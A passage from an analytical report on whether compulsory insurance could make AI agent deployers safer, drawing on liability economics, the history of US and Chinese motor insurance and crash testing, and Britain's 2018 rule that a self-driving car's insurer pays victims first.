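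Firms may also restructure to avoid liability. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that the desire to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. They inferred the motive from where small firms multiplied, so the estimate is less direct than the evidence from Texas. Still, a large company could plausibly run its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets. A mandate would remove much of the benefit of doing this, because the subsidiary would have to insure too.

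### When the victims are customers

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out a general test for whether insurance reduces harm on balance. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up. He says that he completed the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

Trout first asks why a policyholder might already take too little care. It may have too few assets, expect a government bailout, be racing competitors or be overconfident about rare disasters. If none of these applies, insurance can only add moral hazard. He then asks whether insurers could correct the problem, which depends on who buys the cover, what kind of risk it covers, who the insurers are and how the insurance market is organised. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurers' corrections outweigh the moral hazard it creates. Trout does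 not try to measure either effect, so his test can help identify where insurance might reduce harm, but not by how much.

The invented firms have an incentive problem for insurers to correct, but their victims are clients. Trout expects insurance to help less in such cases because customers already put pressure on a seller to be safe. An uninsured firm leaves its client with an expected loss of $18,000 a year without the control and $7,200 with it. A client who understood this would pay up to $10,800 a year more to a firm that used the control, so the firm would buy the $8,000 control without a mandate. Shavell goes further, arguing that asset and insurance requirements tend to do more harm than good when a firm's only victims are its customers.

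Both arguments depend on what customers know. A car-rental company choosing reservation software is unlikely to ask which credentials the supplier's coding agent can find. Trout reviewed the economic literature and found that care tends to fall further below the ideal level when customers know less about a product's safety. Insurers can help without a mandate, because an insurer that risks its own money has a reason to check a firm's safety before vouching for it. A large client can also make insurance a condition of the contract, but small clients rarely have the bargaining power to do so.

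Outsiders cannot demand that a deployer carry insurance, so the case for making it compulsory is strongest for them. But a mandate would do little for people like the drivers who found no booking unless the legislature also strengthened their legal claims. Without that change, it would mostly benefit clients, some of whom could have demanded cover themselves.

Compensating victims is a separate reason for a mandate, and Shavell suspects it is the main reason such laws exist. He doubts that it is enough to justify them, because lawsuits are an expensive way to pay victims. He cites a study of the US liability system, which found that victims received only 42% of what defendants paid. Paying victims before anyone argues about fault could reduce that waste, though the later dispute between insurer and developer would add some back.

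### Which firms cannot pay

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, replied that compulsion makes sense only where an activity may cause serious damage and could lead to insolvency. They describe a restaurant robot that drops its plates. The owner can probably pay for ruined food and carpet, but may owe far more if the robot burns a customer. A firm that can pay for one kind of loss may therefore be unable to pay for another.

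For agents, this means comparing a deployer's assets with the harm its agent has the power to cause. A two-person company may need no cover if its agent drafts letters, but may need millions of dollars of cover if the agent moves clients' money. A bank could easily pay a $2 million claim, so insurance would add little to its reasons for care. A mandate for every deployer would therefore make many firms buy cover they do not need. Basing the mandate on agents' permissions would be more precise, but harder to enforce than a rule based on something visible, such as owning a car.

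A compulsory insurance rule would miss some users. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) point out that people who misuse AI, such as terrorists building weapons, may be judgment-proof. Insurance cannot help in these cases because people cannot insure against harm they cause on purpose. They also recommend compulsory cover for certain AI applications.

Developers become judgment-proof only at much larger losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers a bill of $20 billion, which Trout takes to be roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay it. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose ability to pay might depend on whether investors would put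 in more money after a disaster. He used figures from 2025, which go out of date quickly. OpenAI's annual revenue, for example, grew about eighteenfold between 2022 and 2024.

He concludes that large developers might neglect safety more because of competition and overconfidence than because they lack assets. That conclusion does not apply to small deployers, and the mandate he favours would not cover their everyday losses.

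Some losses are too large for any company to pay. Trout puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at about $10 billion worldwide and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at about $16 trillion. Weil and colleagues suggest that the failure of an AI system running critical infrastructure could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ordinary insurance mandate could not cover such a loss, because insurers cannot sell that much cover. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy as much cover as they want, even for lawsuits over much smaller harms.

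## What motor insurance did for road safety and car design

Car insurance has a much longer record than insurance for oil wells or fuel tanks, and it is a natural model for insuring AI. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers set up a research body for AI agents like the one US motor insurers run for road safety. Insurance could have affected road deaths in several ways: governments can make drivers buy it, insurers can charge careful drivers less, and insurers can press manufacturers to build safer cars. There is little evidence that making insurance compulsory saved lives, but considerably better evidence that pricing and work on the cars did.

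### Compulsory insurance and traffic deaths

Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927. By 1975, 22 states had such a law, and by 1997, 45 did. Because the states acted in different years, economists can compare changes in traffic deaths between states with and without a new law. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) makes this comparison for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998.

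Compulsory motor insurance could raise or lower traffic deaths. People who buy insurance only because the law requires it have less to lose from a crash, so they may drive less carefully or more often. People who stay uninsured are breaking the law and may drive more carefully for that reason.

The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. The share fell by a further 1.7 points in states that also checked for insurance when people registered their cars, while checks after accidents made no clear difference.

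The effect on deaths was much less clear. After a mandate, deaths fell slightly across the whole period but rose slightly within four years of the law, and neither change was statistically significant. When Cohen and Dehejia separated the duty to insure from the checks that enforced it, they found that the duty was associated with more deaths and the checks with fewer.

Cohen and Dehejia then tried to measure the effect of insurance itself. They used the laws as an instrument, which is an outside event that changes how many people have insurance but shouldn't affect deaths in any other way. They estimated that each one-percentage-point drop in the share of uninsured drivers led to about 2% more deaths, and they conclude that insurance made the newly insured drivers less careful.

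That estimate seems too large. If 1% of drivers were of average risk, they would account for about 1% of deaths, so the deaths they account for would have to triple to raise the total by 2%. Uninsured drivers may well be more dangerous than average, but the implied change would still be very large. The estimate also implies that a law that cut uninsured driving by 2.4 points should have raised deaths by about 5%, but Cohen and Dehejia found no clear rise in their direct comparison. The figures on uninsured drivers start only in 1976, so the two calculations cover different years, which may explain part of the gap.

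Another problem is that the industry infers the number of uninsured drivers from injury claims, assuming that insured and uninsured drivers crash equally often. If insurance changes how people drive, it distorts this count. Cohen and Dehejia reply that the distortion could change the size of an effect but would not produce one where none existed. They also cite an earlier study by Richard Derrig and colleagues that found no significant effect of compulsory insurance on deaths.

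The amount of cover may matter too. *On the Road Again*, a study of US states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states raised the minimum cover. It attributes this to high minimums giving some drivers more insurance than they need, which weakens their reason to take care. The invented firms, by contrast, bought the approval control only when their cover was large, but their insurer could see the control and charged less for it.

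### Limiting the right to sue

Some states also changed who pays after a crash. Under a no-fault system, injured people claim from their own insurer, whoever caused the accident, and the law limits their right to sue the other driver. Massachusetts adopted such a system in 1971, and 16 states had one by 1975.

Most states that adopted no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier studies had not separated the effects of the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia compared no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance. They estimated that no-fault raised deaths by about 6%, or between 2,400 and 3,200 a year nationwide. Within four years of a law's passage, the increase was smaller and no longer significant.

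Other studies disagree about whether no-fault increased deaths. Elisabeth Landes found in 1982 that it had, but Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reran her calculation with more years of data and found the opposite. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) covered 1982 to 1994 and found higher death rates under no-fault, after allowing for the possibility that states' accident records had influenced their choice of law. RAND's *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (by the economist David Loughran) covered 1967 to 1989 and found no evidence that no-fault had raised fatal accident rates in the 16 states.

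The disagreement is not surprising, since only 16 states made the change, all within a few years in the 1970s, when fuel shortages and a new national speed limit were also changing how people drove. A result that reverses with more years of data is a weak basis for predictions about AI agents.

Still, the concern is sound, because no-fault pays victims quickly but also protects careless drivers from lawsuits. An insurer-pays-first scheme would pay victims quickly but keep the deployer liable, so it wouldn't necessarily weaken the deployer's incentive to take care. But if the premium were flat, the deployer would be in much the same position as a driver under no-fault.

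### Premiums that depend on past claims

The simplest way to charge careless drivers more is to raise the premium after a claim, which insurers call experience rating. China provided a large test of it. From 2015, its insurance regulator made the price of voluntary cover depend more on past claims, introducing the change region by region. A driver with one claim in the previous year had paid 10% more than a driver with none, and paid 15% more after the change.

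Li and Zheng (2024), in *Experience Rating and Moral Hazard in Insurance Markets*, followed more than seven million policies over four years and compared regions that had adopted the reform with those that had not. Liability claims fell by 28%. Li and Zheng calculate that this would mean about 800,000 fewer accidents between cars each year once the reform covered the whole country.

Claims for damage to drivers' own cars fell by about half, but Li and Zheng attribute 46% of that fall to drivers not reporting accidents. Small claims fell the most, as one would expect if drivers were paying for minor repairs themselves to protect their discount. Li and Zheng use liability claims to measure safer driving because drivers have less choice about reporting damage to someone else.

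A deployer would face the same temptation. If a firm's agent sent a client's payment to the wrong account, the firm might refund the money and tell nobody. The insurer would count fewer losses, and nobody else would learn from the mistake.

Drivers can also escape a surcharge by moving to an insurer that doesn't know their history. Dionne and Liu (2021), in *Effects of Insurance Incentives on Road Safety*, studied an earlier trial in one Chinese city, where premiums began to depend on past claims and traffic violations. Claims fell relative to another city without the reform. But as Li and Zheng note, the trial city also made insurers share their claims records, so claims may have fallen partly because drivers could no longer avoid surcharges by switching insurers.

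Experience rating would have little effect on the thousand invented firms, even with perfect records. To make the approval control worth buying, a claim would have to raise the firm's later premiums by about $1.33 million in total. A firm with $200,000 could not pay that and would probably close. The insurer would also learn little from a clean record, since even firms without the control rarely have a loss.

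Experience rating suits small, frequent losses, such as those from a chatbot that keeps quoting the wrong refund policy. For rare, large losses, the insurer has to look at what the policyholder does before a loss occurs.

### Devices that record driving

Car insurers can now monitor driving directly. In 2008 the US insurer Progressive launched a programme in which drivers plugged a small device into their cars. It began in six states and had reached 43 by 2012. The device records behaviour such as speeding, hard braking and night driving, and careful drivers get a discount. These records are useful because bad driving is far more common than accidents. *Welfare Implications of Proprietary Data Collection* (Reimers and Shiller, 2018) reports that Progressive found drivers who braked hard more than eight times in 500 miles were 73% more likely to have an accident.

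Comparing monitored and unmonitored drivers can be misleading, because careful drivers have more to gain from volunteering to be monitored. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, separated this selection effect from the effect of monitoring itself, using data on more than a million customers of one large US insurer. The insurer monitored volunteers only during their first six months, so Jin and Vasserman could compare the same people with and without the device. They used unmonitored customers to account for other changes over the same period.

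Monitored drivers made 23% fewer claims while the device was in the car than afterwards. The device ran for only part of the six months, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that a full period of monitoring would have made these drivers about 30% safer. This change in behaviour explained 64% of the gap between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and the rest arose because safer drivers chose to take part.

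Both effects are valuable to an insurer, but only safer driving reduces accidents. If safe drivers merely identify themselves, they pay less and others may pay more. Jin and Vasserman warn that the 30% figure applies to volunteers. People who refuse monitoring may be less able to change how they drive, so compulsory monitoring would probably achieve less per driver.

Reimers and Shiller used the dates on which five insurers introduced monitoring to estimate its effect on fatal accidents across whole states. They found that each additional insurer reduced the number of vehicles in fatal accidents by 1.6%. The average state had 2.88 programmes in 2014, which implies a total reduction of about 4.6%. Surveys suggested that 9% of drivers had enrolled, so Reimers and Shiller calculated that enrolled drivers had roughly halved their risk.

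Reimers and Shiller tried to rule out other causes. If a state had improved its roads when monitoring arrived, accidents there would have fallen for everyone. They therefore compared cars by state of registration, including when those cars crashed elsewhere, and still found a reduction in the first few years.

The halving is nonetheless doubtful. Jin and Vasserman cite an estimate that monitoring covered less than 4% of the market in 2014. With 4% of drivers enrolled, the same arithmetic would mean that enrolled drivers cut their risk by more than 100%, which is impossible. Jin and Vasserman also report that the insurer they studied introduced its programme up to four years later in some states than Reimers and Shiller had assumed. The insurer ran trials before the full launch, which may explain the difference in dates. Jin and Vasserman's own estimate, which uses individual claims, is more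 reliable.

Whether the improvement lasts is less certain. Reimers and Shiller found that the benefit faded after about three years, which they attributed to the short monitoring periods. Jin and Vasserman's drivers also had more claims once the device was removed. Ebert, McDonald and colleagues tested simulated insurance programmes on US drivers in *A national randomized field experiment testing the impact of simulated usage-based insurance*. eDriving, a driver-safety company, reports that participants sped and braked hard less often and kept up the improvement after the payments ended. That experiment was on driving habits, though, and braking hard less often may not reduce injuries.

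A firm could switch on its AI agent's approval control for an inspection and switch it off the next day, so its insurer would need to keep checking. Some firms would object because an agent's logs may contain client data. Drivers also dislike monitoring. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer would want $93 to accept being monitored.

Insurers had a commercial reason to develop the monitoring devices. Reimers and Shiller found that the first insurer to offer monitoring in a state raised its profits there by about 14%, although the gain almost disappeared after three or four competitors had followed. Jin and Vasserman calculate that if the law forced an insurer to publish its monitoring data, it would collect less data and consumers would be worse off. A rule for AI agents could therefore require insurers to share records of losses, so that firms can't hide a bad history, while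 letting each insurer keep its monitoring data private.

### How insurers changed the cars

Insurers affect how people drive through pricing, but they can also try to make cars safer. Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. At first it mainly paid for other people's research. William Haddon, a doctor who had been the first head of the federal road safety agency, took over in 1969 and had the Institute do its own research. Motor insurers still fund it. They also fund the Highway Loss Data Institute, which has pooled their claims since 1972 and publishes insurance losses by make and model.

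Joint funding matters because safety research helps every insurer. An insurer that paid for crash tests by itself would reduce its competitors' claims along with its own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* counts safety research and lobbying for stricter rules among the ways, besides pricing, that insurers can reduce losses.

In 1995 the Institute began crashing part of each car's front into a barrier at 40 miles an hour and publicly rating each model from good to poor. The government's frontal test at the time used the car's full width. The Institute added a side-impact test in 2003 and later reported that drivers of cars with a good side rating were 70% less likely to die in a driver-side crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. It adjusted for differences such as the driver's age and sex, since careful people may buy safer cars. The Institute was evaluating its own test, but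 a difference that large is unlikely to come entirely from who bought the cars.

The tests also changed how manufacturers built cars, sometimes too narrowly. In 2012 the Institute introduced a test in which the barrier hit only the outer quarter of the car's front on the driver's side. Only three of the first eleven models earned a good or acceptable rating, and manufacturers soon strengthened their designs. In 2016 the Institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. Several manufacturers had improved the tested side more than the other. The Institute began rating the passenger side the following year.

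Insurers promoted airbags mainly through politics and the courts. General Motors had offered airbags as an option in the mid-1970s and sold only about 10,000 cars with them. In 1977 the federal government ordered manufacturers to install airbags or automatic seat belts from the 1982 model year, but the Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981. State Farm, a large car insurer, challenged the cancellation in court, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not properly justified it. The government issued a new rule in 1984, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

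The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017. State Farm's lawsuit helped preserve the rule, but regulators wrote it and Congress made airbags universal. The insurers also had a financial interest, because fewer serious injuries meant smaller claims, while manufacturers and their customers paid for the equipment.

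Automatic emergency braking was more of a joint effort between the Institute and the regulator. The Institute found that it prevented about half of the crashes in which one car runs into the back of another. In 2016 the two persuaded 20 manufacturers, which together had nearly the whole US market, to make it standard by September 2022. The regulator expected the agreement to achieve this three years sooner than a rule could have, and all 20 had fulfilled their promise by the end of 2023.

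Manufacturers agreed quickly, partly because the agreement required little of them. A braking system could qualify through tests at 12 and 25 miles an hour. In 2024 the regulator adopted a binding rule that requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour. The deadline at adoption was 2029. Insurers can speed up the adoption of a technology that already works, but manufacturers are unlikely to volunteer for a standard they expect to be expensive.

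Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the overall improvement in road safety was due to insurers. US deaths per mile driven fell by about four-fifths between 1966 and 2019. Seat-belt laws, action against drunk driving, better roads and better emergency medicine all contributed. In 1968, US courts also began to hold manufacturers liable for designs that made crash injuries worse. The insurers' influence is clearest in the crash ratings, because insurers chose the tests and manufacturers redesigned cars to pass them. Buyers mattered too, because a poor rating would not hurt a manufacturer if nobody read it.

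Insurers changed car design through published tests, lobbying and a lawsuit against the government, and none of this depended on recovering claims from carmakers. The insurer-pays-first scheme is meant to influence developers mainly by making them reimburse insurers, and the history of the car offers little evidence that this would work.

### Claims against self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are closer to AI agents, and insurers already have some claims data on them. In December 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo published a study comparing liability claims over 25.3 million driverless Waymo miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Per mile, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury. Compared with human drivers of recent car models, which often have driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

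The injury figure depends on very few cases. Waymo had two injury claims, both still open at the time, while human drivers would have produced about 26 over the same distance. A 2025 comparison of crashes, rather than claims, over 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The results agree, but Waymo helped write the claims study and its researchers published the crash study.

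These comparisons show how soon an insurer can judge an automated system under good conditions, but not whether insurance made Waymo's cars any safer. Waymo knows exactly how far its cars have driven, so an insurer can calculate a rate per mile. Insurers of AI agents usually have no comparable unit. Writing a thousand letters and making a thousand bank transfers both count as a thousand tasks, but the possible harm is very different.

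Waymo also builds the driving system and runs the fleet, so the company that pays for a crash can fix the software. PocketOS, by contrast, ran an agent that other companies had built. Britain's rule that a self-driving car's insurer pays first is meant for a similar situation, in which the car's owner did not write its driving software.

### What AI agents have in common with cars

Insurers could price and improve cars because of several conditions, and AI agents meet only some of them.

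- Car accidents are common and similar to one another. Even so, the average driver in Jin and Vasserman's data made a liability claim only about once in ten years, so insurers needed a great many drivers to see a pattern. Agents' small mistakes may be frequent enough for this, but large losses are not.
- Cars of the same model are nearly identical. Agents are partly standard, since Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. But two firms with the same model may give it very different permissions, so a good record at one says little about the other. Heavy reliance on three suppliers also means that one fault could affect many policyholders at once.
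- A car's design changes slowly enough for insurers to gather claims and act on them. Agents don't meet this condition. Trout and colleagues put the doubling time for the length of task an agent can complete at roughly four months, and they expect prices that rely on past losses to lag behind.
- Motor insurers have pooled their claims for decades. Insurers of AI agents have yet to build anything comparable. Trout and colleagues propose a shared incident database, compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and an anonymous reporting system modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation.

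Data sharing is the easiest of these to fix, because it needs only agreement among insurers or a legal requirement. Trout and colleagues point to a precedent in US medicine, where researchers pooled malpractice claims and used them to improve practice. They say this helped cut deaths sharply while insurance became easier to get.

The speed of change is harder to deal with, but crash tests suggest one answer. The Institute could rate a new car model before anyone had died in one. Insurers could test a new version of an agent in the same way, for instance by giving it a stray credential and checking whether it deletes anything. They could also count requests to delete live data or pay an unfamiliar account, much as Progressive counted hard braking. They would first need to show that these warning signs predict real losses, and they would need to vary the tests so that developers couldn't prepare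 only for what is tested, as some carmakers did by strengthening only one side of the car.

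## The British rule that the insurer of a self-driving car pays first

Since 1930, British law has required motorists to insure against injuring other people. A victim usually claims against a careless driver, and the driver's insurer pays. If software was driving, there may be no careless driver to sue. The victim could sue the manufacturer, but that requires expert evidence and costs too much for the small claims that make up most road accident cases.

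Under Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer of a self-driving car must pay the victim, and can then claim against anyone else who was responsible. Part 1 came into force in England, Wales and Scotland in April 2021. According to James Goudkamp's *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, the government also considered making injured people claim from their own insurers, but thought this would be too disruptive and costly.

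### Which cars and which crashes count

Under section 1, the rule covers only vehicles on a list that the Secretary of State for Transport keeps. To be listed, a vehicle must in the minister's opinion be capable of driving itself safely in at least some circumstances, and it must be legal to use it that way on public roads. Goudkamp, a legal scholar, points out that the rule covers every car on the list, even one the minister should never have listed, and no others, however well they drive. If a listed car can drive itself safely on a main road but not in a crowded city street, someone it injures in the city may still have a claim.

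The car must also have been driving itself at the time. Section 8 defines this as operating in a mode in which nobody is controlling the car or needs to monitor it. Goudkamp thinks this definition is too narrow. Suppose a car steers itself but its driver has to watch the road, and a fault makes it hit a pedestrian before any driver could react. The insurer owes nothing under the Act because the car needed monitoring. The driver was not careless either, so the pedestrian can only sue the manufacturer.

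Some crashes will happen while control is passing between the person and the car. A single policy has to cover both the person's driving and the car's, so two insurers can't blame each other. But the insurer may still gain by arguing that the person was driving, because it would then have to pay a third party only if the person was careless, and would owe the person nothing for their own injuries.

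### What the insurer owes

Section 2 makes the insurer liable for damage from an accident that the car caused. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The person in the driving seat can also claim, whereas ordinary compulsory insurance covers only the other people a driver harms.

The Act defines damage as death, personal injury and harm to property, excluding the car itself, goods it was carrying for payment, and property in the insured person's care. It caps property claims at £1.2 million per accident but sets no cap for injuries. Purely financial losses do not count, so a rule for AI agents would need a different definition of damage.

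The victim must still show that the car at least partly caused the accident. In *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, Phillip Morgan expects courts to ask whether the accident would have happened without the car's involvement. He considers this narrower than the rule for ordinary cars, whose policies must also cover harm "arising out of" their use. Under that test, if a self-driving car brakes correctly for a child and a lorry runs into the back of it, the car is a cause of the crash, though most people would blame the lorry driver.

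The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reviewed the whole subject in a joint 2022 report. They recommended replacing the list with a fuller approval process but, as Morgan notes, proposed no other changes to the Act. The courts will therefore have to decide what "caused by" means.

Section 2 also makes the owner of an uninsured vehicle liable, though only if the vehicle is exempt from the duty to insure, as those in the service of the Crown are. Goudkamp and Morgan describe this as applying to uninsured vehicles generally, but a victim has no claim under the section if a private owner breaks the law by not insuring. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, a fund that insurers pay for, compensates people hit by ordinary uninsured cars. In its 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the government said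 it was working with the Bureau to give victims of uninsured self-driving cars a way to get compensation.

### When the victim or the owner was careless

Section 3 reduces the payment if the victim was partly to blame. In an ordinary case, a court compares the victim's carelessness with the defendant's. An insurer has not driven carelessly, so section 6 treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault. Under section 3, the court must then apply whatever reduction would be right if the victim had sued somebody else, but the section does not specify whom. Goudkamp calls these provisions "nothing short of an embarrassment". He suggests that the court might imagine a human who had driven in the same way as the car, and Morgan adds that it might instead imagine a claim over a defective product.

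Goudkamp would have preferred to drop the reduction, or to base it only on how far the victim fell short of reasonable care. The Law Commissions accepted that the wording was complex but did not think changing it was a priority before there were real cases. Most insurers had told them the wording was good enough.

The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident was wholly due to that person's carelessness in letting the car drive itself when that was not appropriate. It must still pay anyone else who was hurt.

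Section 4 protects outsiders in a similar way. A policy may exclude or limit cover for accidents that result directly from software changes the policy prohibits, or from a failure to install safety-critical updates. But these exclusions and limits apply only when the injured person is insured under the policy. If the car hits a pedestrian, the insurer must pay the pedestrian in full and can then recover the money from the insured person who made the change or missed the update, as far as the policy allows. The threat of recovery gives owners a reason to keep the software up to date, though a weaker one if they have few assets.

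Morgan thinks the rule on updates is too harsh. An owner who blocks updates on purpose can lose cover, but so can one who keeps the car in a rural garage with a poor signal and ought to have known that an update was missing. Morgan would reduce the payment according to how careless the owner had been. The rule applies only to safety-critical updates, meaning those without which the car would be unsafe to use, and this limits the problem somewhat.

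### One crash from impact to recovery

Suppose a listed car is driving itself at dusk and hits a cyclist who has no lights. Her injuries are worth £400,000 in damages. She claims against the car's insurer and does not need to find out who wrote the software. The insurer agrees that the car was driving itself and caused the crash. They settle on a 25% reduction for the missing lights, and the insurer pays her £300,000.

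Section 5 gives the insurer its own claim only after a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement fixes the amount it owes. Anyone else who was liable to the cyclist is then liable to the insurer to the same extent. If the manufacturer would have had to pay her £300,000, it must pay the insurer £300,000.

Unlike in ordinary subrogation, a cap that the policyholder has agreed to does not bind the insurer, because the insurer is in the position of the cyclist, who has no contract with the manufacturer. If the car's owner were the injured person, the owner's contract might matter.

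The insurer cannot profit from the claim. If it recovered £340,000 from the manufacturer because a court valued the cyclist's claim more highly, it would have to give her the extra £40,000. The manufacturer never has to pay more in total than it owed the cyclist.

According to Goudkamp, the victim generally has three years from the accident to sue, and the insurer has two years from the settlement. If the cyclist settled after 18 months, the dates would be as follows.

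| Months after the crash | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the cyclist |
| 18 | The insurer settles with her, and its right to claim against others arises |
| 36 | The cyclist's ordinary time limit for suing ends |
| 39 | The car's records could be deleted, if the government adopts the Law Commissions' proposal |
| 42 | The insurer's time limit for suing the manufacturer ends |

### Getting the car's records

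The people in a self-driving car may not have been watching the road, so an insurer will depend on the car's own records. The 2018 Act has no rules on what a car must record or who may see the records. The Law Commissions recommended that cars record the date, time and place whenever self-driving is switched on or off, the car asks a person to take over, or the car detects a collision. They also wanted whoever controls the data to be required to disclose it to insurers where this is necessary to decide claims fairly and accurately.

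They proposed keeping the records for 39 months, which gives the victim three years to sue and adds three months to retrieve the data. This suits the victim's claim better than the insurer's. In the example, the records could be deleted three months before the insurer's last day to sue. If the cyclist had sued at the end of her third year, the insurer's two years would not have started by then. A careful insurer would copy the data as soon as it received a claim, but it needs access to do so.

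The call for evidence accepted the recommendation on disclosure and said ministers would consider making it compulsory. Manufacturers generally support sharing data to settle liability, but want the amount to be proportionate, and some of the data may be commercially sensitive. Without a legal duty, insurers would have to negotiate access by contract. Morgan thinks they would have some leverage, because they can refuse to insure models whose manufacturers don't cooperate. The law firm DWF was more concerned, warning in *Clearing the road ahead* (June 2026) that liability would be hard to settle without time-stamped data showing whether the car was driving itself.

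The insurer can pay the cyclist once it knows that the software was in control. To recover that money from the manufacturer, it may also have to show why the software failed, which could require sensor data and expert analysis.

### The 2024 Act and the position in late 2026

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with safety regulation and leaves the insurer's liability in place. It will replace the list with an authorisation system. According to the government guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), each authorised vehicle will need a company, probably its manufacturer or software developer, to be responsible for ensuring that it continues to meet self-driving standards. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The same company may fill both roles.

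The 2024 Act lets the government make data sharing with insurers a requirement for authorisation and operators' licences, but it did not impose the duty to disclose data that the Law Commissions wanted. It also created another way to make developers pay. As the law firm CMS explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers can issue a redress notice to a regulated company if it breaks a requirement and road users suffer loss, damage or "annoyance". The notice depends on that breach, so nobody would need to prove that the product was defective.

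Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force, but the government plans to bring it into force in the second half of 2027. The part that allows permits for driverless passenger services took effect early, on 15 May 2026. Until the full system is in place, the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires driverless pilot vehicles to be listed under the 2018 Act and to have insurance that covers the section 2 liability.

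Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but every car has a licensed driver who is ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the journey. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process. Waymo had planned to start a commercial service in London in September but still had no permit on the 15th, according to *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026). In October, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) found that no fully autonomous passenger service had launched anywhere in Europe.

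Wayve's cars need monitoring, so a crash in one would fall under the ordinary law on careless driving. No insurer is publicly known to have paid a victim under section 2 or recovered money under section 5, and there has been little opportunity because no driverless service is running. An insurer could have settled a claim privately, but there is no public record to show whether victims are paid quickly or manufacturers reimburse insurers.

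### Whether victims of software should have a better claim

Goudkamp questions why Parliament created a special rule for victims of self-driving cars. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car is paid without proving fault, while one hit by a human driver must prove the driver was careless. Which kind of car hits someone is a matter of luck, and he asks why compensation should not depend on something like how badly the person was hurt. The difference may extend to bystanders, since someone who suffers psychological harm from seeing a stranger run over normally cannot claim against the driver, but the 2018 Act has no such restriction.

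The difference will matter less as self-driving cars replace ordinary ones, but Goudkamp expects that to take decades. He thinks Parliament gave too little thought to alternatives such as a state compensation fund, or requiring suppliers of self-driving cars to arrange the insurance. Under the present rule, British motorists pay through their premiums even if a foreign company was responsible, unless insurers recover the money.

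Morgan objects that the rule violates "tech-impartiality", the principle that the law should not favour one of two equally risky technologies. Strict liability makes a self-driving car more expensive to insure than an equally safe human driver, because its insurer also pays for accidents that were nobody's fault. This could discourage people from using self-driving cars.

This effect depends on how often human drivers escape liability. Suppose people and software each cause ten crashes over the same distance, and courts would find the human driver careless in nine. The software's insurer pays for ten crashes, about 11% more than the nine that the drivers' insurers pay for. Both scholars say that British courts already hold drivers to a standard close to strict liability, so the real difference may be modest. A self-driving car that crashes much less often than people do would still be cheaper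 to insure.

A small difference in cost doesn't settle whether the rule is fair between victims. Morgan suggests considering strict liability for human drivers as well, which would remove the unequal treatment without taking anything away from people hit by self-driving cars. Strict liability for AI agents would raise the same fairness objection if a client could recover for a blameless mistake by an agent but not for the same mistake by an employee.

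### Recovery suits as a form of regulation

Morgan nonetheless sees a benefit in the Act that he thinks Parliament never spelled out. Insurers can indirectly regulate manufacturers by suing them and by charging more to insure dangerous models, which makes those models harder to sell. While an injured cyclist has one accident and little money for experts, an insurer can compare accidents across a whole model range, combine claims and choose a strong test case. It may even sue when the costs exceed the damages, if winning would help it recover on later claims.

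Some insurers may avoid suing manufacturers they do business with, but Morgan considers the law itself the greater obstacle. Section 5 gives the insurer only the claims the victim already had. It must still prove negligence by the manufacturer or rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the British law on defective products, which fits software badly:

- It covers "goods or electricity", so it is doubtful whether it applies to an update sent over the internet.
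- The defect must have existed when the manufacturer supplied the product. A fault that a later update introduced, or that the system learned on the road, may fall outside it.
- The manufacturer has a defence like the one in the European directive for defects that were undiscoverable at the time. With machine learning, a fault may become discoverable only after an accident.

The European Union's revised directive covers software but does not apply in Britain. The Law Commissions' proposals left section 5 unchanged, and the government's call for evidence still lists the 1987 Act as a way for insurers to recover from producers. Morgan concludes that when the car itself causes an accident, the insurer will probably end up bearing the loss.

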